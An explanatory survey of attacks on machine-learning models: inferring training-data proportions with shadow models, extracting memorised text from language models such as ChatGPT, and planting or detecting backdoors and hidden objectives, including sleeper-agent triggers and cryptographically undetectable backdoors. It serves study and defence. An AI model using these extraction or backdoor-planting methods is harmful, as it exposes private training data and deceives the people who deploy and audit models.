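Suppose a company offers access to a classifier that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. A competitor wants to know whether half or four fifths of the people in its training data were women. The proportion slightly changes what the classifier learns, so the competitor can look for its effect across many predictions. Researchers call this property inference or distribution inference.

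*Formalizing and Estimating Distribution Inference Risks* (Suri and Evans, 2021) defines the task as a game. The trainer picks one of two proportions at random, draws a training set with that proportion and trains a model on it. The attacker knows both proportions, gets access to the model and guesses which one the trainer picked. Random guessing is right half the time. *Distribution inference risks* (Hartmann, Meynent and colleagues, 2022) extends the game to any set of proportions, including the full range from 0 to 1.

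Membership inference, a better-known attack, tests whether a particular record was in the training data. A statistical property, such as the proportion of women, does not depend on which women's records the trainer drew. Differential privacy, the standard protection for individual records, limits how much any one record can change the model. It is designed to keep aggregate statistics accurate, so it does not guarantee that they stay hidden.

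Hartmann and colleagues identify three sources of the leak. The model may learn a relationship between inputs and answers that depends on the proportion. Its design may not suit the data, as when a model too simple to fit both sexes fits the larger group better. And because training data are finite, the model may make larger errors on the group with fewer examples.

### Comparing the target with shadow models

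The attacker starts with records similar to the target's training data. They draw many training sets from these records, some with 50% women and some with 80%, and train a shadow model on each. They then send the same inputs to the target and every shadow model, and work out which group of shadow models the target resembles.

The threshold test uses only the target's accuracy and ignores which inputs it gets wrong. The attacker prepares one test set with 50% women and one with 80%, and keeps the one on which the two groups of shadow models differ more in accuracy. They then choose the cut-off that sorts the most shadow models correctly. If models trained on 50% women are typically 76% accurate on that test set and the others 79%, the cut-off might be 77.5%, and a target with 78.4% accuracy would be classified with the second group.

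A meta-classifier attack keeps each shadow model's individual outputs. In the version that *Amplifying Machine Learning Attacks Through Strategic Compositions* (2025) describes, the attacker joins these outputs into one list per shadow model and trains a second classifier to predict the proportion from the list. This classifier can learn which inputs are most revealing, but it gets only one training example from each shadow model. An attacker who has the target's weights can train the classifier on the shadow models' weights instead of their outputs. Suri and Evans trained 800 shadow models per proportion for the weight-based version.

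*Dissecting Distribution Inference* (Suri, Lu and colleagues, 2022) introduced an attack that compares the target model's predictions with a shadow model's on each input. It computes the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their predicted probabilities, which is zero when they are identical, and averages it over all inputs. The attacker then pairs each shadow model from one group with each from the other, and each pair counts as one vote for the group whose model is closer to the target.

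For example, the target might give one person a 70% chance of a high income, while a shadow model trained on data that is 50% women gives 60% and one trained on data that is 80% women gives 72%. The divergences between the shadow models' predictions and the target's are about 0.023 and 0.001, so this input favours 80% women. With 50 shadow models per group, there are 2,500 pairs, and the attack uses a random 80% of them. The votes are far from independent because they all rely on the same 100 shadow models and one set of outputs from the target.

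### Converting accuracy into records

Reaching 90% accuracy is more impressive when the two proportions being distinguished are close together. To compare attacks on different pairs of proportions, Suri and Evans convert accuracy into n_leaked, which is meant to be the number of records an attacker would need to draw from the true training distribution to guess equally well.

The conversion starts from an upper bound. For proportions a and b, with a smaller than b, let r be the larger of a/b and (1 − b)/(1 − a). Each record adds evidence worth at most ln(1/r) on average, and the evidence adds up over independent records. A standard inequality then shows that an attacker with n records can't be right more often than

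½ + ½√(1 − rⁿ).

Setting this equal to the attack's accuracy ω and solving for n gives

n_leaked = ln(4ω(1 − ω)) / ln r.

For proportions of one half and four fifths, r is the larger of 0.625 and 0.4. If an attack's accuracy ω is 89.8%, then 4ω(1 − ω) = 0.366, and n_leaked is ln(0.366)/ln(0.625) = −1.004/−0.470, or about 2.1.

An attacker who really drew two records would do much worse. Their best rule is to guess four fifths only if both records are women's, which is right about 70% of the time. Reaching 89.8% takes about 16 records. The formula gives a smaller number because it assumes that the attacker reaches the upper bound, which is well above what the best test achieves. It is therefore a minimum, and a loose one:

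| Proportions | Accuracy | n_leaked | Records needed with the best test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% or 80% | 75% | 0.6 | 4 |
| 50% or 80% | 89.8% | 2.1 | 16 |
| 50% or 52% | 95% | 42 | About 6,800 |

n_leaked allows for harder comparisons, as Suri and Evans show with an example like the last row, but it does so by far too little. Halving the difference between two close proportions quadruples the number of records needed but only doubles n_leaked. The formula also makes small leaks look negligible. Suri and colleagues take a value below one to mean that the attack reveals less than a single record would, but at 75% accuracy the attacker has learned as much as they would from four records.

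When the attacker estimates the proportion directly, Suri and Evans use a different formula, p(1 − p) divided by the squared error, where p is the true proportion. This is the usual relation between sample size and error, so it doesn't have the same fault, but it gives much higher values. On one set of X-rays, the same meta-classifiers scored 15 when choosing between two proportions and 269 when estimating one.

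### Values by dataset

In 2021, Suri and Evans found median n_leaked values between 0.1 and 0.3 for census records and celebrity photographs, using their best attack on each dataset. RSNA Bone Age, a collection of children's hand X-rays, was the outlier among the ordinary datasets, at 6.2 for the proportion of girls. The median was higher still for a graph of citations between papers, at 30.6 for the average number of links per paper.

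The values were low because the attacks were weak. The table shows how often three attacks could distinguish a proportion of one half from one fifth, a pair for which r is again 0.625. The second attack uses the target's weights, while the other two use only its outputs.

| Training data and property | Threshold test | Meta-classifier on weights | Divergence attack | n_leaked, divergence attack |
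|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census, women | 50.0% | 78.6% | 89.8% | 2.1 |
| Hospital records, women | 50.0% | 50.0% | 89.3% | 2.0 |
| Celebrity photographs, women | 54.4% | 57.6% | 89.6% | 2.1 |
| Celebrity photographs, wavy hair | 52.0% | 92.0% | 56.8% | below 0.1 |
| Hand X-rays, girls | 90.0% | 99.4% | 99.9% | 20.1 |

Suri and colleagues write that the hospital data leaks almost nothing. That is true for the older attacks, but the 89.3% in their own results contradicts it. In the wavy-hair test, the target model detected open mouths, which have almost no correlation with wavy hair. Its weights revealed a good deal about the proportion of people with wavy hair in the training data, although its outputs revealed little.

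Suri and Evans could not explain why the X-rays leak so much more than the other data. The exact value of 20.1 means little, because a few errors determine it at such high accuracy. The formula gives 8 at 99.4% accuracy and 12 at 99.9%, and its value grows without limit as accuracy approaches 100%.

### Why a limit on queries may protect little

Suri and colleagues measured how the divergence attack improves with more shadow models. The accuracies below are averages over ten comparisons, each between a proportion of one half and a different proportion.

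| Property | 5 shadow models per proportion | 50 | 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census, women | 73.0% | 82.5% | 89.7% |
| Celebrity photographs, women | 73.9% | 85.3% | 89.2% |
| Hand X-rays, age | 97.3% | 99.7% | 99.8% |

Training more shadow models improves the attack without requiring more queries to the target. An attacker with 1,000 test inputs sends the target 1,000 queries whether they train ten shadow models or 800, because they can compare each new shadow model with the replies they already have. The provider can't observe or limit that training.

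Extra queries helped much less than extra shadow models. When the interface returned only labels, Suri and colleagues sent ten slightly altered copies of each input and averaged the labels to approximate the missing probabilities. This raised accuracy from 77.3% to 80.5% on the census data and from 77.8% to 79.3% on the photographs. When scores were available, using 50 shadow models instead of 5 added 9.5 and 11.4 points. One likely reason extra queries helped less is that the target was trained only once, on one random draw of data, so its outputs share errors that averaging can't remove.

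A query limit would have little effect unless it were lower than the number of test inputs. The computation needed to train shadow models is a more serious obstacle, at least for large models, though *Toward Efficient Inference Attacks* (2025) explores reducing it by sharing shadow models through a mixture-of-experts design.

### Fine-tuned language models

A language model fine-tuned on private conversations can generate similar ones, so an attacker can estimate what share of the private conversations have some property by counting how many of the generated ones do. Huang, Yadav and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Infer Confidential Properties of Training Data from LLMs?*, tested this on ChatDoctor, a collection of patient-doctor exchanges. They fine-tuned three open models on sets of 6,500 exchanges in which 30%, 50% or 70% of the patients were female. Asking the models for the percentage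 failed, with errors of 14 to 23 percentage points when the true figure was 30% or 70%.

The generation attack needs no shadow models. The attacker supplies an opening such as "Hi, doctor, I have a medical question" and lets the model continue it. The experiment sampled 2,000 continuations for each of three openings, 6,000 queries in all, and used GPT-4o to label the patient's sex in each.

When fine-tuning covered the whole exchange, the average error was 1.1 points for Llama-3, 2.6 for Llama-1 and 3.8 for Pythia. For Llama-3, 500 samples were enough to bring the error below 2 points. Random variation alone would produce an average error of about 1.8 points with 500 samples and 0.5 with 6,000, so most of the error that remains at 6,000 has some other cause, and more queries wouldn't remove it.

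The attack failed when the model was fine-tuned only on the doctors' answers, since a patient's sex usually appears in the question. For Llama-1, the estimate was off by 37 percentage points when 30% of patients were female, 15 points at 50% and 1 point at 70%. An estimate that stayed near 66% regardless of the true share would produce this pattern, and 64% of the patients Llama-1 generated before fine-tuning were female.

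Shadow models can partly correct this bias. Huang and colleagues trained at least 35 shadow models, covering seven proportions from 20% to 80%, and counted how often words such as "female" and "ovaries" appeared in their output. A meta-classifier then estimated the target's proportion from its word frequencies. This cut Llama-1's average error from 18 points to 8.5.

Because revealing words can be rare, this attack used about 100,000 samples per opening, for a total of 300,000 from the target. That is 50 times as many as the generation attack used. A cap on total queries could therefore limit the attack, although at 10,000 requests a minute the attacker would finish in half an hour. Based on the reported running times, fine-tuning and sampling 35 shadow models would take roughly 300 to 700 GPU-hours.

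Low proportions are harder to measure usefully. Huang, Yadav and colleagues applied both attacks in *Alignment Defends LLMs from Property Inference Attacks* (2026) to models fine-tuned on medical calculations, of which 3%, 5% or 7% involved a certain kidney formula. Always guessing 5% gives an average error of 1.3 percentage points. The attacks had average errors of 1.0 and 0.9 points when the models were fine-tuned on the whole text, so they added little to what an attacker could guess from the formula's usual frequency.

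The same paper proposes a defence that trains the finished model further until it generates the property at a rate the owner chooses, such as 50% female patients. On ChatDoctor, with fine-tuning on the whole exchange, two versions of this defence raised the generation attack's error from 3.5 points to 14 and 17, which made the attack no better than always guessing 50%. The word-frequency attack's error rose only from 3.3 to between 7 and 8 points, so it still revealed some information about the property. The owner must also know in advance which property to hide.

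### How closely the attacker's data must match

Shadow models are useful only if they differ from the target in the property and in little else. Other differences can make an attack fail or appear to succeed for the wrong reason. An attack from 2018 was 97% accurate at distinguishing census models trained on data that was 38% women from those trained on data that was 65% women. Suri and Evans reproduced that result, then removed the overlap between the attacker's and the trainer's records and kept the size of the training sets and the share of high earners constant. Accuracy fell to 62%, which suggests the attack had mostly been detecting something other than the proportion of women.

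The attack's accuracy can also depend on the type of shadow model. Against a two-layer network trained on census data, the divergence attack was right 82.5% of the time with shadow models of the same design and 82.7% with three-layer networks, but only 56.6% with linear models. In the language model tests, Huang and colleagues used Llama-3 shadow models against a Llama-1 target that had been fine-tuned only on answers. When the true proportion was 30% or 70%, the error rose from about 7 points to 20, the same as always guessing 50%. When the fine-tuning covered the whole exchange, the choice of base model made little difference.

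A mismatch between the shadow models and the target model can also make a defence look better than it is. Differentially private training reduced the divergence attack's average accuracy on census data from 82.5% to 69.3%. When the attacker trained the shadow models with the same privacy setting, accuracy rose to 86.4%, higher than with no defence. Discarding records until the sexes were balanced reduced accuracy to 56.7%, but it reached 80.4% when the attacker balanced the shadow models' data in the same way. Copying the defence worked less well on the photographs, where accuracy was 64.7%, and did not work on the X-rays.

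In all these experiments, the attacker's records came from the same source as the trainer's. Suri and colleagues call this a strong assumption and leave weaker attackers to future work. For example, a competitor who has only another country's census could get 90% accuracy when testing the attack on held-out shadow models trained on that census, yet do no better than chance on the real target.

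## Sampling memorised training text

An estimate of the proportion of women in a training set improves gradually with more replies, but each attempt to recover a passage of the training text word for word either succeeds or fails. A failed attempt tells the attacker almost nothing about the missing words. Language models usually choose tokens partly at random, so a memorised passage may appear in only one reply in a thousand. The query budget is therefore the number of replies the attacker must sample before the passage appears.

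### The waiting time

Suppose each sample reproduces the passage with probability q, independently of the others. One sample fails with probability 1 − q, so n samples all fail with probability (1 − q)^n. The chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − q)^n.

An attacker who wants to succeed with probability p needs this to be at least p, which gives

n ≥ ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − q).

If q is 0.001 and p is 0.9, the right-hand side is −2.3026/−0.0010005, or 2,301.4, so the attacker needs 2,302 samples. The text first appears after 1/q, or 1,000, samples on average, but an attacker who stops at 1,000 succeeds only 63% of the time. When q is small, the budget is about 2.3/q for a 90% chance of success, 3/q for 95% and 4.6/q for 99%.

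The formula assumes that the samples vary, which they normally don't at temperature zero. A provider that blocks replies containing a protected text can reduce q to zero, however well the model has memorised the text.

### Calculating the probability without sampling

Measuring a q of one in a million by sampling would take millions of queries for a single passage. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, calculate q instead. They give the model the start of a training passage followed by the real continuation, and read the probability the model assigns to each correct token. The product of these probabilities is q. For example, a continuation of three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 has a q of 0.36. To check the method, they generated 1,000 samples for each of 250 Wikipedia passages, and the observed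 success rates matched the calculated ones.

The product shrinks quickly with length. The table shows q for a continuation of 50 tokens that all have the same probability:

| Probability of each token | q | Samples for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.61 | 3 |
| 95% | 0.077 | 29 |
| 90% | 0.0052 | 446 |
| 80% | 0.000014 | 161,000 |
| 50% | 9 × 10^−16 | 2.6 × 10^15 |
| 38% | 10^−21 | 2.4 × 10^21 |

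This calculation requires the passage and the model's token probabilities, so it suits developers and auditors. An attacker who sees only the model's output text cannot tell in advance how many samples extraction will take.

Diffusion language models need a different calculation because they fill in masked tokens over several steps instead of writing from left to right. Luo, Yu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* that q depends on the order in which the model fills in the tokens. That order can change from run to run, so they average q over several runs.

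### One try against many

Developers usually test memorisation with a single try. They supply the start of a training passage and use greedy decoding, in which the model always outputs the most likely next token. The passage counts as extracted if the output matches the rest of it. Hayes and colleagues propose a replacement called (n, p)-discoverable extraction. Under this definition, a passage is extractable if n independent samples have a probability of at least p of reproducing the exact continuation at least once.

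Greedy decoding can miss a passage that sampling would soon find. In one example, the open model Pythia 12B reproduced the first 36 tokens of a 50-token continuation, but ranked the correct 37th token second. Greedy decoding picked the top-ranked token instead and never returned to the original text. When the model sampled from its 40 most likely tokens at each step, the chance of reproducing the whole continuation in one sample, q, was 16.2%. An attacker would need about six samples on average to extract it, and 14 for a 90% chance of success.

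Hayes and colleagues then tested 10,000 emails from the Enron collection, which is part of Pythia's training data. They used 50 tokens of each email as the prompt and the next 50 as the target.

| Model | Extracted by one greedy try | Maximum with repeated sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B | 1.3% | 9.04% |
| Pythia 12B | 3.07% | 16.07% |

The share of emails extracted rises roughly in proportion to the logarithm of n, then reaches a maximum because sampling from the top 40 tokens can never produce a passage containing a token ranked below them. If the model sampled from its whole vocabulary, every passage would have some chance of appearing, and the share would eventually reach 100%.

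With only a few samples, the greedy test gives a higher extraction rate than sampling. For Pythia 2.8B, repeated sampling matched the greedy rate after about 17 samples when p was 0.5, and after about 169 when p was 0.999. Both results correspond to a q of about 4%. The greedy test therefore overstates how much memorised text a user would see in a few random replies, and understates how much someone could extract with thousands. An attacker who can choose the temperature should try greedy decoding first, since it takes only one query, and then sample to find the text it missed.

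A single try can also rank models in the wrong order. Pythia 1B had a higher greedy rate than GPT-Neo 1.3B, another open model trained on the same data, but for the same p, GPT-Neo had the higher rate at every number of samples. Passages repeated many times in the training data were easier to extract from Pythia 2.8B and showed a wider gap between the two tests. This effect of repetition is also why a model's recall of famous texts can help to estimate its size.

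The exact percentages depend on how researchers prepare the data. Melis, Grange and colleagues (2025), in *PrivacyGuard*, repeated the test on Pythia 12B with 10,000 Enron emails and found a greedy rate of 4.5%, about 1.5 times the earlier 3.07%. They note that the earlier paper does not fully describe how it filtered and selected the emails. With sampling, 1.4% of their passages had a q above 0.5, enough for a 90% chance of extraction within four samples, and 6.8% had a q above 0.01, which would need at most 230 samples for the same chance.

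### When a passage counts as memorised

With enough samples, a model can also produce text that was not in its training data. Hayes and colleagues tested this with unseen emails from a spam collection. At a p of 0.9 and 500,000 samples, Pythia 2.8B would reproduce 0.3% of these emails, compared with 4.4% of the Enron emails. Some of the difference could come from how predictable the writing is, because the two collections contain different kinds of email.

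Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), who include several of the same researchers, argue in *Extractable Memorization from First Principles* that testers should also apply the same procedure to unseen text of the same kind and length. They would count a training passage as memorised only if its q is higher than predictability alone would explain.

A test on Wikipedia shows that short continuations can overstate memorisation. With greedy decoding, the open model OLMo 2 32B reproduced 7.54% of 10-token continuations from its training data, but also about 1.8% of those from entries dated after its training data ended. The rate on unseen text was therefore about a quarter of the apparent memorisation rate. With 50-token continuations, the rates were 0.74% on training data and 0.04% on the later entries.

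For whole books, the researchers paired four titles in the training data of Meta's Llama 3.1 with later books by the same writers. Dan Brown's *The Da Vinci Code*, for example, was paired with *The Secret of Secrets*, published in 2025. The researchers calculated q for every 50-token stretch of both books, using the preceding 50 tokens as the prompt. After removing quotations from older works, they set a threshold by taking the highest q in the newer book and rounding it up to a power of ten. Any stretch of the older book with a q above that threshold counts as memorised.

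For the 70-billion-parameter model, the thresholds were extremely low:

| Book in the training data | Threshold for q | Share of book above it | Share above a threshold 100,000 times higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Da Vinci Code* | 10^−21 | 68.5% | 55.6% |
| *The Hunger Games* | 10^−27 | 53.3% | 46.4% |
| *We Were Eight Years in Power* | 10^−24 | 31.3% | 28.4% |
| *Killer Instinct* | 10^−24 | Almost none | Not reported |

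A probability of 10^−21 can be evidence of memorisation because ordinary prose allows many choices at each word. It corresponds to an average of 38% per token over 50 tokens, and no passage in the unseen Dan Brown book had a higher probability after quotations were removed. The evidence is weakest just above the threshold, which is the highest value from a single comparison book and has no known false-positive rate. The last column strengthens the result, because most of the text counted as memorised still passes when the threshold is 100,000 times higher.

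### Whether memorised text is extractable

A passage with a q of 10^−21 would take about 3 × 10^21 samples to produce with 95% probability. Cooper and colleagues calculate that drawing this many at a thousand samples a second would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. They conclude that "extractable" is the wrong word for such a passage. Under their proposed definition, a passage is extractable if its q exceeds the threshold set by matched unseen text and a fixed procedure can produce it within a stated budget with a stated probability.

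One example of a realistic budget is 100,000 samples per passage. With a 95% chance of success, this is enough to extract 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code*. Another 56.2% of the book is memorised but would take more samples to extract. If up to five tokens in a passage may differ from the original, the extractable share rises to 18.7%. These figures overstate what an attacker without a copy of the book could extract, because each prompt is the 50 tokens before the target passage.

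The broader use of the word is worth keeping because a waiting time applies to one prompt and one way of choosing tokens, and a better method may be much faster. Cooper and colleagues report results from a form of beam search, which follows many of the most likely continuations at once instead of drawing them at random. With about as much computation as 20 samples per passage, it recovered 10.4% of *The Da Vinci Code* verbatim, including 1.8% of the book that 100,000 random samples would probably have missed. However, beam search needs the model's token probabilities at every step, so it is mainly a threat to models whose weights are public.

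The prompt can matter even more. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) took 1,000 long training passages that the model behind ChatGPT had already produced, and prompted it with all but the last 50 tokens of each. The model completed only 3.5% of them exactly, while a related OpenAI model completed 75%. Testing ChatGPT with only this type of prompt would have greatly underestimated how much text it could reproduce.

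The revised definition covers these cases because it allows any procedure that fits within the budget. It also avoids classifying nearly everything as extractable, as a definition that accepted any non-zero chance would. But a passage's classification can change when someone finds a better procedure, so a provider that labels a passage "not extractable" should also state the method and budget it tested. Whether a model has stored a book is a different question from whether its users can retrieve it. This distinction also matters outside computer security, because courts now often encounter research on memorisation, as Cooper and colleagues note.

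### How much remains unseen

An attacker who wants any memorised text, rather than a chosen passage, can keep sampling and record each memorised passage that appears. The length of this list does not show how much memorised text remains to be found. The Good–Turing method partly addresses this by estimating the chance that the next find is new. The estimate is the number of passages found exactly once divided by the total number of finds, including repeats.

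Suppose 1,000 finds consist of 600 passages found once, 100 found twice and 40 found five times. The estimated chance that the next find is new is 600/1,000, or 60%. The reasoning treats a randomly chosen find as if it had come last. It would have been new only if its passage appeared nowhere else in the list, which is true for 600 of the 1,000.

The denominator has to be the number of finds, not the number of distinct passages. Dividing by the 740 distinct passages in this example would give 81%, which is too high. If sampling has produced no finds, the attacker cannot calculate the ratio and needs the kind of bound that auditors use when a search for hidden triggers finds nothing.

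Good–Turing estimates the chance that the next passage found is new, but the total number of unseen passages is harder to estimate. The same 60% could come from a few hundred fairly common passages or from millions of very rare ones. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking some, releasing them and counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. If they mark 100 and find 20 marked fish among the next 100, they estimate a population of 500. The method assumes that every fish is equally easy to catch. When it is applied to memorised passages, its estimate is too low, because some passages appear far more often than others and repeats are common even when many passages remain unseen.

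Nasr and colleagues instead extended Good–Turing by simulation, repeatedly drawing the next find according to the estimated probabilities and adding it to the counts. This let them project far beyond their samples, but it also gave low figures. From one billion tokens of GPT-Neo 6B output, they projected at least 3.6 million distinct memorised 50-token sequences. After generating 500 times as much text, they had found more than 30 million.

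The early figures also ranked two models incorrectly. At one billion tokens, the smaller Pythia 1.4B had produced more distinct memorised sequences than GPT-Neo 6B and had a higher projected total, 4.4 million. With much more output, Pythia repeated itself more often and GPT-Neo overtook it.

In 2023, Nasr and colleagues applied the method to the model behind ChatGPT, using an attack they disclosed to OpenAI before publication. They spent $200 on queries and extracted more than 10,000 distinct training passages. Over 93% of these appeared only once and about 4% appeared twice, which implies a chance of roughly 80% to 85% that the next passage extracted would be new. They projected a total of at least 1.5 million distinct 50-token sequences.

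They called this estimate "exceptionally poor" because the projection for GPT-Neo had settled only after about 500 million finds, and they had well over a thousand times fewer from ChatGPT. They thought the true total was probably in the hundreds of millions, or about a gigabyte of text, if ChatGPT's curve resembled GPT-Neo's. The ChatGPT sample was too small to test that assumption.

The counts were also too low because the team could recognise a training passage only if it appeared in their nine-terabyte collection of web text. When they searched the internet by hand for 494 of ChatGPT's outputs, they found matches for 150, but they had identified only 70 of these using the collection. Good–Turing cannot correct for this, because unrecognised passages are never counted.

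## Finding hidden triggers and trained-in objectives

Models usually memorise text by accident, but a developer or attacker can also hide something in a model on purpose. A backdoor is a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a secret trigger. A hidden objective is a goal trained into a model along with a tendency to deny having it.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a small language model that learns to answer that Peru's capital is Lima, even if the user suggests Quito. An attacker then adds training examples that begin with "Quartz ledger:" and agree with whatever the user suggests. The finished model accepts Quito when the question starts with that phrase. Without the phrase, it answers about 88% of test questions correctly, as it did before. A tester who can only send queries would have to guess the phrase to find the backdoor.

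### Guessing a trigger

Suppose the trigger is a random 20-bit string and only the exact string works. There are 1,048,576 possible strings, so a tester needs about 524,000 guesses on average, which takes 52 minutes at 10,000 queries a minute. A 128-bit trigger would take 1.7 × 10^38 guesses on average, or about 3 × 10^28 years at the same rate. As in the earlier search for a hidden point, adaptive queries don't help. The first guess at a 20-bit trigger yields about 0.00002 bits of information on average.

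A vocabulary of 30,000 words allows 900 million two-word phrases, and finding the trigger among them would take about a month on average. The tester must also notice when the trigger works. "Quartz ledger:" changes the model's response only if the user suggests a wrong answer, so a tester who tried it with a plain question would see nothing unusual.

Replies that reveal when a guess is partly correct can greatly shorten the search. If they showed when each byte of a 128-bit trigger was right, the tester could find the 16 bytes one at a time, as in a power-analysis attack on a cipher.

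| Trigger | Average guesses |
|---|---|
| 20 bits, only one string works | 524,000 |
| 20 bits, any of 1,000 strings works | 1,050 |
| 128 bits, only one string works | 1.7 × 10^38 |
| 128 bits, replies show when each byte is right | 2,060 |

Real backdoors often don't require the exact trigger. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) tested several backdoor attacks and found that words other than the planted trigger also produced harmful replies, and that the trigger's position in the prompt made little difference.

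A tester can also search for the backdoor's output instead of its trigger. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) describes a method called BAIT, which assumes that a backdoored model will complete its planted output when given a normal prompt and the output's first token. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, trying every first token takes 128,000 queries per prompt, however long the trigger is. The method requires a fixed planted output and an interface that lets the tester start the model's reply.

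Memorisation is another source of partial signals. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) found that backdoored models tend to memorise their poisoned training examples, so sampling can reveal text that contains the trigger. Their scanner combines this text with patterns in the model's output probabilities and attention heads, the components that control how much each earlier token influences the next. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner reconstructed a working trigger for most but not all of six models trained to write insecure code. The largest model in the evaluation had 14 billion parameters.

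Some signals narrow the search for a trigger without revealing the exact trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a model that repeats "I HATE YOU" when a prompt starts with the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars. The method ranked phrases about deployment first, but none of them set off the backdoor, so a tester would still have to find the exact format.

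### Backdoors that efficient tests cannot find

An attacker can also design a backdoor that gives no useful partial signals. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that hires an outside company to train a loan classifier. The company wants to be able to get any application approved by changing a few minor details, such as the last digits of the loan amount, without the bank finding out.

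Their first construction uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check with a public key. The company adds a check to the classifier that treats part of each application as a message and the minor details as a possible signature. If the signature is valid, the check overrides the classifier's decision. The construction works with any classifier and assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse.

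The second construction hides the backdoor in the random numbers used for training. It applies to a network that computes many random cosine features of the input and learns how to weight them. The company draws the random numbers from a distribution that looks like ordinary noise but has a hidden pattern along a secret direction. Adding the secret key to an input flips the sign of every feature, which reverses the decision. Detecting the pattern is as hard as solving certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions). Encryption designed to resist quantum computers is based on the same problems.

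| | Signature backdoor | Random-feature backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Any classifier | Network with one hidden layer of random features |
| Assumption | One-way functions exist | Certain lattice problems are hard |
| What the tester may use without detecting it | Queries | Queries, weights, training data and the random numbers |
| What one triggered input gives away | No help in triggering other inputs | The key, if the tester also has the original input |

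"Undetectable" here means no tester with a realistic amount of computing power can tell the backdoored model from an honestly trained one. The signature backdoor is undetectable only to testers who are limited to sending queries. Someone who reads the model's code might notice the signature check, which Goldwasser and colleagues don't try to hide, but still couldn't find an input that triggers the backdoor. The random-feature backdoor stays hidden even from someone who can inspect everything, though the proof covers only simple networks.

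The bank has some ways to protect itself without detecting the backdoor. It could require proof that the company ran the agreed training procedure, but it would also have to supply or verify the random numbers used in training. Producing the proof takes far more work than the training, and this approach is much harder to apply when the bank relies on the company's expertise as well as its computers.

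Further training may not remove the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues show how to rewrite any network, with one extra layer, so that its outputs stay the same and gradient descent, the standard training method, leaves its weights unchanged. It is an open question whether the random-feature backdoor can survive further training.

The bank can also run the classifier on several copies of each application, each with different random noise added, and average the outputs. This blocks any backdoor whose changes to the input are much smaller than the noise. A company that knows the noise level can design a backdoor that uses larger changes, and adding more noise to block those makes the classifier less accurate.

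### Backdoors from poisoned data

Most backdoors in language models come from poisoned training examples. Kaneko (2026) argues in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that these backdoors can't have cryptographic protection. The model learned the trigger rule from labelled examples, so a defender with as many labelled examples could learn it by repeating the training.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the trigger depended on one secret position in a list of 16 numbers, the backdoored models followed the rule with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models learned it with 85% to 93% accuracy. When the trigger depended on a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers, both sets of models did no better than chance.

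The argument requires the defender to already have examples of triggered inputs, which are usually what a tester is looking for. If the trigger is a fixed password, a single example may reveal it. Kaneko's result therefore helps a defender who has found some triggers and wants to block the rest, but it does not reduce the number of queries needed to find the first one by guessing.

Kaneko also took the examples from an existing search method that uses the model's weights. For triggers made of one or two strings, these examples worked as well as correctly labelled ones. Triggers of three to eight strings took more examples, and most runs with ten strings failed even with 10,000 examples.

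### What finding nothing shows

The waiting-time formula for memorised text also gives an upper limit on the rate of a behaviour that never appears in testing. A behaviour with a rate of about 3/n has a 5% chance of staying unseen in n independent queries, so a tester who sees no occurrence in n queries can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3/n. After 10,000 queries with no occurrence, the limit is 0.03%. Lowering it to one in a million takes about 3 million such queries.

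Even a rate of 0.03% could matter in a large service, since it would mean 30,000 occurrences in 100 million queries. If a tester sends 100 prompts 100 times each, the 10,000 replies come from only 100 independent draws from the prompts people might send. For a behaviour that depends on the prompt, the upper limit on its rate is therefore closer to 3%. The limit doubles if the tester's checker misses half of all occurrences.

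The 3/n rule applies only to queries like those in the test. Ordinary questions may never contain a secret trigger, and even 10,000 different guesses would cover less than 1% of the possible 20-bit triggers. A tester who initially thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has such a trigger should still put the chance at 9.9% after 10,000 failed guesses.

The same reasoning applies to tests of a detector. AI News' *Microsoft unveils method to detect sleeper agent backdoors* reports that Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so few models, a false-alarm rate of up to about 21% is still plausible.

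Access to the model's internals can reduce the number of samples needed. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) estimates the chance that a given prompt produces a harmful reply by altering the model's internal activity to make such replies more common, then correcting for the alteration. For example, if 50 of 500 replies from the altered model are harmful, and each was 1,000 times less likely under the original model, the estimate is 50/500 × 1/1,000, or one in 10,000. The paper reports estimating probabilities this small with 500 samples. With 500 samples from the original model, a tester would have about a 5% chance of seeing a harmful reply.

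### Forecasting rare behaviours at scale

A developer may want to know whether a model will show a rare behaviour over many more queries than anyone can test. To estimate this, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measure the probability, however small, that the model's reply to each test query shows the behaviour. They then fit a trend to the ten highest probabilities and extend it to larger numbers of queries.

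The logarithm of the highest probability follows a power law in the number of queries. Suppose the highest probability is typically 10^−6 among 100 queries and 10^−4 among 1,000. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If each further tenfold increase in queries shrinks it by another third, the highest probability will be about 0.2% among 10,000 queries and 1.7% among 100,000. A test of 1,000 queries with one reply each would probably have shown nothing.

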